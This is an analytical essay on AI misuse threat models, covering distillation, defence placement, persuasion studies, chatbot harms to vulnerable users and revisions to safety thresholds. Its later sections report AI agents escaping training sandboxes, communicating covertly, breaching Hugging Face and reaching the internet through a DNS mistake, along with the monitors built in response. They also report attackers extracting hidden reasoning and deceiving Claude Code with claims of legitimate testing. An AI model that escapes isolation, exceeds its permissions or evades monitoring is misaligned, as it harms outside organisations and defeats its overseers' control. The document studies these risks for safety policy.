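A rival that can't get a model's weights can still train its own model on that model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges, in breach of its terms. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives in the same month.

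Anthropic said it linked the accounts to the three companies through internet addresses, request details and shared infrastructure, and that other companies confirmed some of its findings. It didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't easily check who was behind the accounts. Heavy use alone wouldn't prove distillation, because an honest business might also send millions of requests.

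Critics called the complaint hypocritical, since Anthropic had trained on other people's work and agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. That is a fair objection to Anthropic's claim to be a victim, but it doesn't affect whether the copies are more dangerous than the original.

Anthropic argued that distilled models are probably dangerous because they are unlikely to keep its safeguards. This is plausible, since Anthropic's filters and account monitoring run on its own servers and a rival can't copy them by collecting Claude's answers. If the rival collects only answers about programming, its training data will also contain few examples of Claude refusing to help with a weapon. But the rival can train its own model to refuse and add its own filters. People can test the finished model for these safeguards, and the results would be better evidence of danger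 than the number of exchanges the rival collected.

It is also hard to tell how much of a rival's ability came from distillation. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, a tiny amount of text compared with the trillions of words and word fragments that developers use to train a large model. But a small set of well-chosen answers can teach a particular skill, so the original developer may have contributed a lot to one dangerous ability and almost nothing to the rival's other abilities.

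A developer can include distillation in its threat model without resolving that question. It can look for coordinated accounts, limit how much new customers can ask, and hide the full reasoning behind answers, which is especially useful for training. These measures also inconvenience honest customers, and they have no effect on a model that a rival has already trained.

### Can a model recognise misuse?

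Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that developers and policymakers rely too much on the model itself to prevent such harms. A phishing email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with a link in it. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails, and honest businesses would lose a useful tool.

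They make a similar argument about biology and disinformation. Most questions that a would-be bioterrorist asks could come from any biologist. Someone who wants to mislead the public can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context later. Research that Wallace and colleagues cite also found that people can cause harm by combining answers that each look harmless, sometimes from several models.

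Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences should be placed where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners, lists of malicious links and banks' fraud checks work whichever model the criminal used, and they don't need its developer's cooperation. This makes them particularly useful against distilled and stolen models.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever the user intends, so a model should always refuse to make them. They first put non-consensual sexual images of adults in the same group, then corrected themselves because a model can't determine whether the person consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restriction is acceptable, but that blocking all emails would not be.

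Their argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. A chatbot that writes one email has very little information about the plan, but an AI agent that researches the target, builds the fake web page and collects the passwords has information about almost the whole crime. A model that breaks into a network step by step also has enough information to identify the break-in. It still may not have reliable information about whether the network's owner hired the user to test its defences, because a criminal can lie about that. Agents therefore give developers more opportunities to detect misuse, but missing context remains a problem.

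O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepting many of their points but objecting to a general rule. He argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that people have to choose case by case. Narayanan and Kapoor also make exceptions and don't call model-level work useless, so the disagreement is mostly about how many exceptions there are.

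They don't excuse the developer either. They want anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Judging an account after hundreds of requests is easier than judging each request as it arrives, and by then investigators may have evidence of an actual attack. They also cite the least-cost avoider principle, which assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For the marketing product, that would often be the firm that checks its clients. For a leaked login, it might be the contractor, or the developer that failed to limit what the login could do.

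The principle is harder to apply to open-weight models. A bank's warning to its customer may be the cheapest way to prevent a particular fraud, but the bank has to pay for it and earns nothing from the model. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that downstream defences impose large costs on the rest of society, and think developers have a moral duty to bear some of them because they profit from the model's good uses. They say there is no legal way to enforce this. Courts can sometimes hold one party liable for another's foreseeable crime, but that would rarely cover what everyone else spends on adapting.

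They also warn that developers have little incentive to look for misuse they can't fix, since finding it would force them to either release a model they knew to be dangerous or hold it back. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, because the company did look and published the result. But the result supported a release OpenAI wanted to make. Its response to an open model that failed such a test would be better evidence of its incentives.

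### Weighing harm prevented against use lost

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) divide misuse into stages, which they call the Misuse Chain, to help choose where to intervene. First an attacker gets the necessary capabilities and carries out the misuse, then the misuse causes harm, and then society responds. A developer or government can restrict the capabilities, for example by limiting access to a model. Others can reduce the harm, as an email filter does, or punish the attacker afterwards.

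Almost every restriction also blocks some legitimate use, so they propose estimating a Misuse-Use Tradeoff:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio compares an intervention's effect on misuse with its effect on legitimate use. For a filter that completely stops whatever it catches, this is the percentage of misuse it catches divided by the percentage of legitimate use it blocks by mistake. (The paper's verbal definition inverts this ratio, but its equation needs the version given here.) If the two ratios multiplied together exceed 1, the intervention prevents more harm than the value of the legitimate use it blocks.

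The figures below are invented. They compare two filters against phishing with a filter on biology questions.

| | Email filter in the model | Email filter at the mail provider | Biology filter in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate uses | 1 million, worth $1 each | 1 million, worth $1 each | 1 million, worth $10 each |
| Misuses | 1,000, costing $200 each | 1,000, costing $200 each | 10, costing $10 million each on average |
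| Value Ratio | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Misuse blocked | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Legitimate use blocked | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| Targetedness Ratio | 2.5 | 90 | 2.5 |
| Harm prevented | $100,000 | $180,000 | $50 million |
| Legitimate use lost | $200,000 | $10,000 | $2 million |
| Misuse-Use Tradeoff | 0.5 | 18 | 25 |

The filter in the model has the same error rate for emails as for biology, but it is worth having only for biology, where the potential harm is much greater. For phishing, the mail provider can detect it better because it can see the sender, the link and the other recipients. Anderljung and Hazell agree with Narayanan and Kapoor on this point, saying that later interventions are usually better targeted because people know more by then. They think the most effective measures against phishing may be those that reduce its harm.

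They still see a role for the developer. The developer of a hosted model can log suspicious requests and investigate an account that is repeatedly used to write messages suitable for fraud. It may also be able to mark the model's output so that others can recognise it. These measures barely affect honest users, and they make the later defences work better. They mostly stop working once someone has a private copy of the weights.

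The ratio can also support a near-total restriction. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of DeepNude, an app built to remove women's clothes from photographs. Blocking it entirely would sacrifice almost no legitimate value. A general-purpose model has many good uses, so a blunt restriction on it needs a much stronger justification.

The harm from misuse is the hardest number to estimate, especially for rare disasters. In the invented biology case, if each misuse cost $100,000 on average instead of $10 million, the result would fall from 25 to 0.25 and the filter would no longer be worthwhile. People who disagree that much can't settle their argument with the equation, but they can use it to see which estimate they need to argue about. The equation leaves out the cost of running the intervention and any loss of privacy, which Anderljung and Hazell discuss separately.

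### When a later defence comes too late

Some harms leave little or no chance to intervene later. Nobody can reliably stop a nuclear weapon in flight, and retaliating doesn't undo the damage, so governments try to keep people from getting the weapon. Anderljung and Hazell apply the same reasoning to chemical weapons, because an attacker can choose from a vast number of targets and may kill many people before anyone responds. They cite two researchers who used a drug-discovery model to list 40,000 toxic molecules in a few hours, including some predicted to be deadlier than known nerve agents.

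To turn a list of molecules into a weapon, someone still has to get the ingredients, make the substance and release it. Anderljung and Hazell think that controls on these later steps, such as requiring chemical suppliers to screen their orders, probably matter even more than controls on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor also stress the physical steps in a biological attack.

The best reason to restrict the model as well is that those defences can fail. If screening stops 90% of dangerous orders and a model's safeguards independently stop half of the people who would place them, 5% of the original attempts get through both, compared with 10% through screening alone. Safeguards that miss half of the attackers would still be worth having, because each successful attack could kill thousands. Anderljung and Hazell similarly argue that a restriction may reduce the number of people able to cause harm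 even if determined experts can get around it by training their own models.

A developer can adjust the safeguards on a hosted model if they block too many scientists. When a developer is deciding whether to release a model's weights, withholding them may be its last chance to intervene if tests show that a retrained copy could help someone make a weapon and nobody can count on stopping that weapon later.

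## Harm from many small uses, or from no attacker at all

Withholding a model can prevent a harm that depends on one dangerous use of it. Other harms build up without any decisive use, in at least three ways:

- Many people deliberately do small amounts of harm, as in fraud and influence campaigns.
- People use a model in ordinary ways and it harms some of them, for example by encouraging a delusion.
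- AI changes the conditions in which everyone acts, with results that nobody intends, such as a loss of trust in evidence.

Fraudsters and propagandists are attackers, so a misuse threat model with a lower severity threshold could include them. Delusions and lost trust can arise without an attacker, so they need a different kind of analysis.

### Fraud and influence campaigns

Scammers use cloned voices and fake video to impersonate people their victims trust. Bengio and colleagues describe executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one. In one study they cite, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time.

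Nobody knows how much people lose this way in total. Reports of incidents involving AI-generated content have risen significantly since 2021, but part of the rise may come from journalists looking harder for such cases. Meanwhile, victims and companies are often too embarrassed to report fraud.

The evidence of harm from influence campaigns is weaker. AI companies have found such campaigns among their users, but little sign that people shared the content widely. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI-generated material makes up only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. One likely reason is that distributing a message often costs more than writing it, so cheaper writing doesn't help these campaigns much.

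Campaigns can also use a model to argue with millions of voters one at a time, which no campaign could previously afford. Political campaigns and covert influence operations have reportedly started using AI for two-way text conversations.

### How well AI persuades people in conversation

The best evidence on such conversations comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The discussions lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

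The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, as the human persuaders. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

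| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| AI | About 13 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| Elite debaters before coaching | 8.3 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points |

Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group.

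The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

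False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants who heard a higher proportion of falsehoods were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. A propagandist who lets a fluent model make things up would therefore be about as persuasive and raise little extra suspicion.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to give to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that formerly raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

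These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Those from the first three experiments who replied did so five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

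One conversation therefore does little to change someone's views permanently, though its effect would not have time to fade if it took place the day before an election. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. A real campaign would also struggle to reproduce the experiment, because the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long discussion with a stranger, while most voters can ignore a campaign's message.

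### Ordinary use that harms some users

Some people have developed strong emotional dependence on chatbots. News reports describe cases of psychosis and suicide after long conversations with them, though some of these cases are still under investigation.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best estimates of the percentage of users who show signs of distress in a given week. The last column applies those percentages to the 700 million weekly ChatGPT users that Bengio and colleagues report.

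| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 490,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,050,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,050,000 |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the rows overlap.

Rare conditions are hard to count because false positives can outnumber real cases. Suppose 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, for a total more than double the true number. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Even the clinicians who judged the model's responses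 for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

The figures also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Many people have psychotic symptoms or suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, and existing vulnerabilities tend to make people use chatbots more. Bengio and colleagues find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. Among the studies they review on AI companions, which are chatbots designed for emotional relationships, some link heavy use to loneliness, while others find that the chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect on social health.

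Better evidence shows that design matters. Several studies have found that products optimised to keep users engaged can foster dependence and reinforce harmful beliefs. Developers also train models on users' ratings, which can reward sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Undeserved praise for an essay is a nuisance, but it is dangerous for a model to agree with someone who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts.

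Nobody intends harm in these cases, but the developer may still be at fault. In the forum discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter places negligent but unintended events between accidents and misuse. That description would fit a company that knew its training encouraged dependence and continued because engagement was good for business.

Google DeepMind divides the problem differently, into four areas of risk. Shah and colleagues treat sycophancy as misalignment, but they list AI companions that distract people from real relationships as a structural risk. A companion that flatters a lonely user could belong to both areas. Of the two, they develop safeguards only for misalignment.

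### Changes that nobody intends

The idea of structural risk owes a lot to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), who objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* to sorting every AI risk into misuse or accident. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, so an analyst looks for the person who misused the system or the part that failed and may overlook the conditions that made the harm likely.

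One proposed test is whether a change in one person's behaviour would have greatly reduced the risk. If it wouldn't, the analyst should look at incentives and institutions. The comparison is with an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

The main historical example is the European railway system before the First World War, which worked as designed and which nobody misused. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a war.

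Pressure to cut safety can also contribute to what looks like a technical accident. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators initially blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

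This crash wasn't purely structural by the test above, because one engineer could have prevented it by insisting on leaving the brake on. But another team under the same pressure might well have made the same choice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore treat structure as a way of explaining risks, including some that look like accidents. Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, made structural risks a separate category, and a separate category is easier to exclude from a safety plan.

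AI developers face similar pressure, which is why Anthropic dropped its promise on absolute risk. A company also has less reason of its own to delay a bad release, because other people bear much of the harm.

Loss of trust in evidence is harder to document. As fake recordings become common, people have more reason to doubt real ones, and a guilty person can more easily dismiss a genuine video as fake. Bengio and colleagues cite warnings that this could weaken evidence in court. The studies they review show that people are bad at spotting fakes, but they don't show that AI has reduced trust. Simple remedies don't work very well. In one study, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people correctly identified from 10.7% to 21.6%.

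### Should a misuse threat model include these harms?

A misuse threat model normally starts with an attacker, but there is no attacker when someone becomes dependent on a chatbot. The developer can describe the person at risk instead. For example, a scenario might specify a user with signs of mania, a conversation of several hundred messages, and a model that keeps agreeing. Testers would then know whom to simulate, as they do with an attacker profile. The lack of an attacker is a bigger problem for modeling loss of trust, because there is no single user to simulate either. Fraud doesn't have this problem because it involves an attacker.

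Thresholds for these harms are also hard to set. Nobody can say how many emotionally dependent users are too many, whereas a developer can call a model dangerous once it gives novices meaningful help with a biological weapon. Developers can now test whether a model is more persuasive than human experts, but passing that threshold doesn't imply a catastrophe. In experiments, the leading models have already passed it in text conversations, and most of the effect disappears within months. This supports OpenAI's view that persuasion fits poorly in its Preparedness Framework.

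Thresholds work better for how a model treats vulnerable users. A developer could require safe responses in, say, 95% of difficult test conversations about delusions. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, as is the point at which help with a weapon becomes "meaningful".

A more serious objection is that it is hard to tell whether a product caused the harm. If a user with a history of mental illness has a breakdown after months of heavy chatbot use, the conversations may have caused it, made it worse or had no effect. A company that restricted its product on such evidence might remove something that was helping people.

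However, developers have usage data that nobody else has, and they control which version of a model each user gets. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025, it estimated that responses falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common in sensitive conversations. It could also randomly assign users to different versions and compare signs of distress over several months. Ethics would limit such experiments, since no one should deliberately give a suicidal user the less safe version. Chat records also don't show whether someone lost a job or went to hospital. But outside researchers have very little access even to these records, so when a developer cites the difficulty of attributing harm to its model, that difficulty is partly due to missing evidence that the developer is best placed to collect.

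Another argument is that the remedies are outside the developer's control, which is largely why Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe agree that a single company or country can't solve many of these problems, but they see this as a reason for collective action. For example, a law requiring every developer to run the same tests would remove the advantage of skipping them.

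A developer has much more control over harm to its own users. It can stop rewarding flattery, direct people to crisis services and suggest breaks during long sessions. It can also reduce some of the danger from persuasion. Since audiences mostly can't detect false claims, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that accuracy will depend on the people who build and deploy the models. Slowing a model to human speed would remove its advantage, but it would also make the product much worse for everyone else.

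The best argument for leaving these harms out of frameworks is probably focus, which is also why the Frontier Model Forum wants frameworks to stay narrow. A company that applied its framework to every social harm might never release anything, or might start ignoring the framework. Developers can also learn from early cases of fraud or dependence, which they can't safely do with weapons. Even the *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope in 2026, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. But it kept fraud, manipulation and emotional dependence, so its scope is still broader than that of most developers' frameworks.

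Early cases help only if someone looks for them and has the authority to act on them. Many small harms can add up to more expected damage than a rare disaster, as in the earlier comparison of fraud with attacks on a power grid. A developer could assign diffuse harms to other staff, with their own tests and limits, so that its weapons team stays focused. This would work well if those staff could also delay a release.

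### The other processes, and whether they can block a release

Developers mostly handle these harms through usage policies, behaviour specifications and product tests.

In October 2025, OpenAI revised its behaviour specification, the Model Spec, to make explicit that a model should respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to mental distress. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its baseline safety tests for future releases. The baseline tests in this area previously covered suicide and self-harm.

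More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, some by writing ideal responses and others by rating the model's answers. OpenAI also wrote detailed descriptions of good and bad behaviour, so the tests don't simply penalise warmth. In one example, a user prefers talking to AI over real people, and the model thanks the user but encourages human contact.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* compares the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model. An AI grader checked each response for content that OpenAI's policies forbid.

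| Test | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

The August model failed about half of the test conversations, but OpenAI chose difficult ones, so that rate doesn't apply to emotional conversations in general. The gains are still large, and clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o also found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses. But OpenAI designed the tests, trained the model and reported the results. Good scores also don't establish that fewer users became dependent.

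Long conversations are a particular concern because a delusion can develop over hundreds of messages. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that the company's systems had sometimes failed in sensitive situations and listed long conversations as an area to improve. By October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide. It has since tested summaries that give a model safety-related context, and reports a 39% improvement in safe responses on suicide and self-harm with GPT-5.5 Instant.

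OpenAI can withhold any model, but it didn't say in its October announcement that a poor score on emotional reliance would block a release. It set no minimum score and didn't say who would decide. The High threshold in the Preparedness Framework is much stricter because it can hold up a release.

OpenAI released the update even though the extremism score fell by 0.8 percentage points between the two versions. Such a small drop may be due to chance, and the other improvements probably justified the release. But without a published minimum, outsiders can't tell how far a score would have to fall before OpenAI delayed a model.

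## How threat models change when new misuse appears

Developers write most of a threat model before release, when they can only guess what people will do with the model. They later learn from misuse, accidents and new test results where they guessed wrong. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a process for updating the policy as a common feature of companies' frameworks.

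### The revision cycle

A developer starts revising its threat model when it sees signs of a new risk. Its monitoring might flag an account, or investigators might ban a group of accounts and study what the owners were doing. A victim, a journalist or a security firm might report an attack. A test might show that a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't.

The developer then must check whether an existing scenario covers the case. If one does, the developer may only need to repair a safeguard. Otherwise, it can change an existing scenario, write a new one, or decide that the harm doesn't meet its criteria for coverage. The examples below are hypothetical.

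| What the developer learns | What it may need to change |
|---|---|
| Beginners are carrying out attacks that seemed to require experts | The attacker |
| Criminals are reaching the model through a customer's product | The route |
| A model that scored below the threshold gives real attackers a lot of help | The threshold, or the tests behind it |
| Attackers have found a way around a filter | The safeguard |

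A company can fix a filter in hours without telling anyone, but changing a published threshold takes longer. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic publishes the new version by the date it takes effect and records the differences in a changelog.

Anthropic also promises an extra risk analysis between its regular Risk Reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. But if criminals found a new use for an existing model, the policy wouldn't require a public analysis until the next regular report, which could be six months away.

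### Anthropic's threshold for new weapons

Anthropic has described the attacker in its highest weapons threshold in three ways since March 2025. The table draws on the company's update log and the texts of versions 3.0 and 3.4. The last column uses the wording of version 3.4, from July 2026, whose changelog records no change to this threshold since May.

| | March 2025 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
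|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | "moderately resourced state programs" | Threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| What the model does | Substantially improves their ability to develop weapons | Significantly helps them make or obtain weapons and use them | Replaces a scarce specialist, so that the team can do everything from design to release |
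| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological |

The February version extended the threshold to actors other than states but dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. It required the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In May, Anthropic lowered the required harm to that of events comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and raised the amount of help a model must give.

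Neither the February threshold nor the May one is stricter in every case. One hypothetical model halves the time that a team with its own world-leading specialist needs to build a weapon far worse than COVID-19. This model would probably cross the February threshold, but perhaps not the May one, because the team already had the specialist. Another hypothetical model lets a team without such a specialist build a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, and it would cross only the May threshold.

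The May wording reflects bottleneck analysis. Anthropic thinks scarce expertise is currently the main barrier to new weapons of this kind, so it asks whether a model removes that barrier. The drawback is that the threshold gives less weight to programmes that have already recruited the experts.

The only reason Anthropic gives for the May change is "to better track the threat model of concern". It doesn't explain what was wrong with the earlier wording, and it cites no misuse or test result. In its changelog, Anthropic explains much more about the threshold for automated research. In July, Anthropic addressed a case raised in discussion, in which AI tools sped up research but overall progress stayed constant because something else slowed it down. It decided that this wouldn't cross the threshold.

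On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross an earlier version of the research threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, it replaced that version. A developer could change a threshold to keep its model from crossing it, but the record doesn't show that Anthropic did this. It was rewriting its whole policy at the time, and it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although the threshold didn't require one. Outsiders could more easily check a developer's reasons for changing a threshold if it also published how its current models scored against the old one.

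### When AI began to carry out intrusions

In many early cyber scenarios, a hacker asked a chatbot for advice. Two of Anthropic's threat reports from 2025 described a much larger role for the model. In August, the company reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Claude helped break into networks, choose what to steal and write the ransom notes. In November, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions.

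A threat model that assumes AI only gives advice would underestimate both attackers. If an agent does most of the work, one criminal may be able to attack as many organisations as a team could before, and the attacker's skill matters less. The attackers in the November case also told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing, so even an agent that could see most of the attack had false information about the attack's purpose.

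Anthropic banned the accounts and improved its detection, but it didn't add a threshold for cyberattacks to its policy.

OpenAI already had a very high threshold for autonomous attacks, called Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach it. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given a general goal. The November attackers relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools and still made some decisions themselves, so their campaign fits better under OpenAI's lower High threshold, which covers large increases in existing risks.

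### False fronts and stolen reasoning

OpenAI's more recent threat reports describe covert influence operations that use AI for more than writing posts. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation of AI-generated social media posts led to a supposed expert institute in Israel. The institute's website contained copied academic work and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

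A second Russian operation had more effect. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*, its operators ran a research centre for Latin America and hired local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The employees interviewed experts and wrote reports, while the operators used ChatGPT for public material and internal reports. OpenAI rated the operation's impact at five, the second-highest level on the scale and the highest it had given any campaign it had disrupted. It found evidence that politicians in several countries had commented publicly as a result.

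OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, also covers an Iranian operation. Its operators used ChatGPT to edit articles about the conflict between the US and Iran and to write emails offering them to editors. Real news outlets published nearly 100 of these articles under the names of seven invented journalists.

These cases weaken the earlier evidence that influence operations using AI rarely reach anyone, but they add little support to the argument that OpenAI should restore a threshold for persuasion. The Russian operators needed staff and a plausible institution, and the Iranian operators needed a competent editor. A test of how far a model can shift someone's opinion in conversation would not have measured any of these. OpenAI's view that monitoring is a better defence therefore seems more reasonable, although the Iranian articles had been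 appearing since July 2025.

Developers might do better to revise the route by which a scenario's harm reaches people. For example, a scenario in which a model writes propaganda aimed at strangers on social media leaves out the honest researchers and editors who pass it on. Developers could add them to the scenario and look for signs such as one account writing under several journalists' names.

Attackers have also found ways around safeguards against distillation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated its models into reproducing their hidden reasoning, which a rival can use for training, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. Hiding the reasoning therefore protects it less than it seems to if a user can get the model to repeat it. In November, OpenAI said it was seeing more attempts at misuse, including by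 groups that wanted to distil its models, CNA reported.

### Attacks with no malicious user

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations although no user had asked them to. In May and June, OpenAI started training several research models that it didn't intend to release. OpenAI says many of the training environments gave the models no internet access and no way to communicate with one another, but a message board emerged among the agents anyway. One of these models later drove the break-in at Hugging Face.

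OpenAI disclosed in July that GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing model, had also been involved. The company was testing the models on a benchmark and had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks, so that refusals wouldn't hide their ability.

Other incidents soon came to light. Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) described six more at OpenAI and a new process for staff to report safety problems. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". That is an allegation in a lawsuit, so a court may not accept the number.

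OpenAI partly anticipated this kind of attack in its 2025 framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted at the time that the framework prominently covered misaligned models inside the company, but that only the cyber category triggered safeguards against them. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cyber, but that rating mainly requires safeguards before release, and this attack came from a test inside the company.

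Similarly, OpenAI hadn't monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It had concentrated on its most advanced training runs and on staff's use of its best models, which it considered the riskiest activities.

### How OpenAI changed its rules

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume. By 18 August, it required monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involved tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

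The new monitor first uses detectors to inspect a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces. The detectors pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators, which look for data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. After one of the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

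OpenAI tested this system on a recording of the Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI built the system after studying the same incident.

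A real incident on 20 September was a better test of the monitor. A model in training exploited a mistake in the network's DNS settings, which help computers find one another, and reached the internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. But OpenAI had again failed to keep a model isolated, two months after the Hugging Face incident. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

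That article summarises OpenAI's 18 November statement of its rules, *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now keeps the environments where it trains frontier models off the live internet, and requires safety cases during training. It has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Isolation is less useful once staff start using a model, because they may give it access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. OpenAI then relies more on the model's training and on monitoring.

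OpenAI also revised its Model Spec. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should now try to understand what people intend and value instead of following instructions literally. OpenAI said its current models didn't yet fully meet this standard.

It isn't clear how far the Hugging Face breach caused the August changes. OpenAI said they were not solely a response to it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Astra's hacking ability would have required stricter controls even without the breach.

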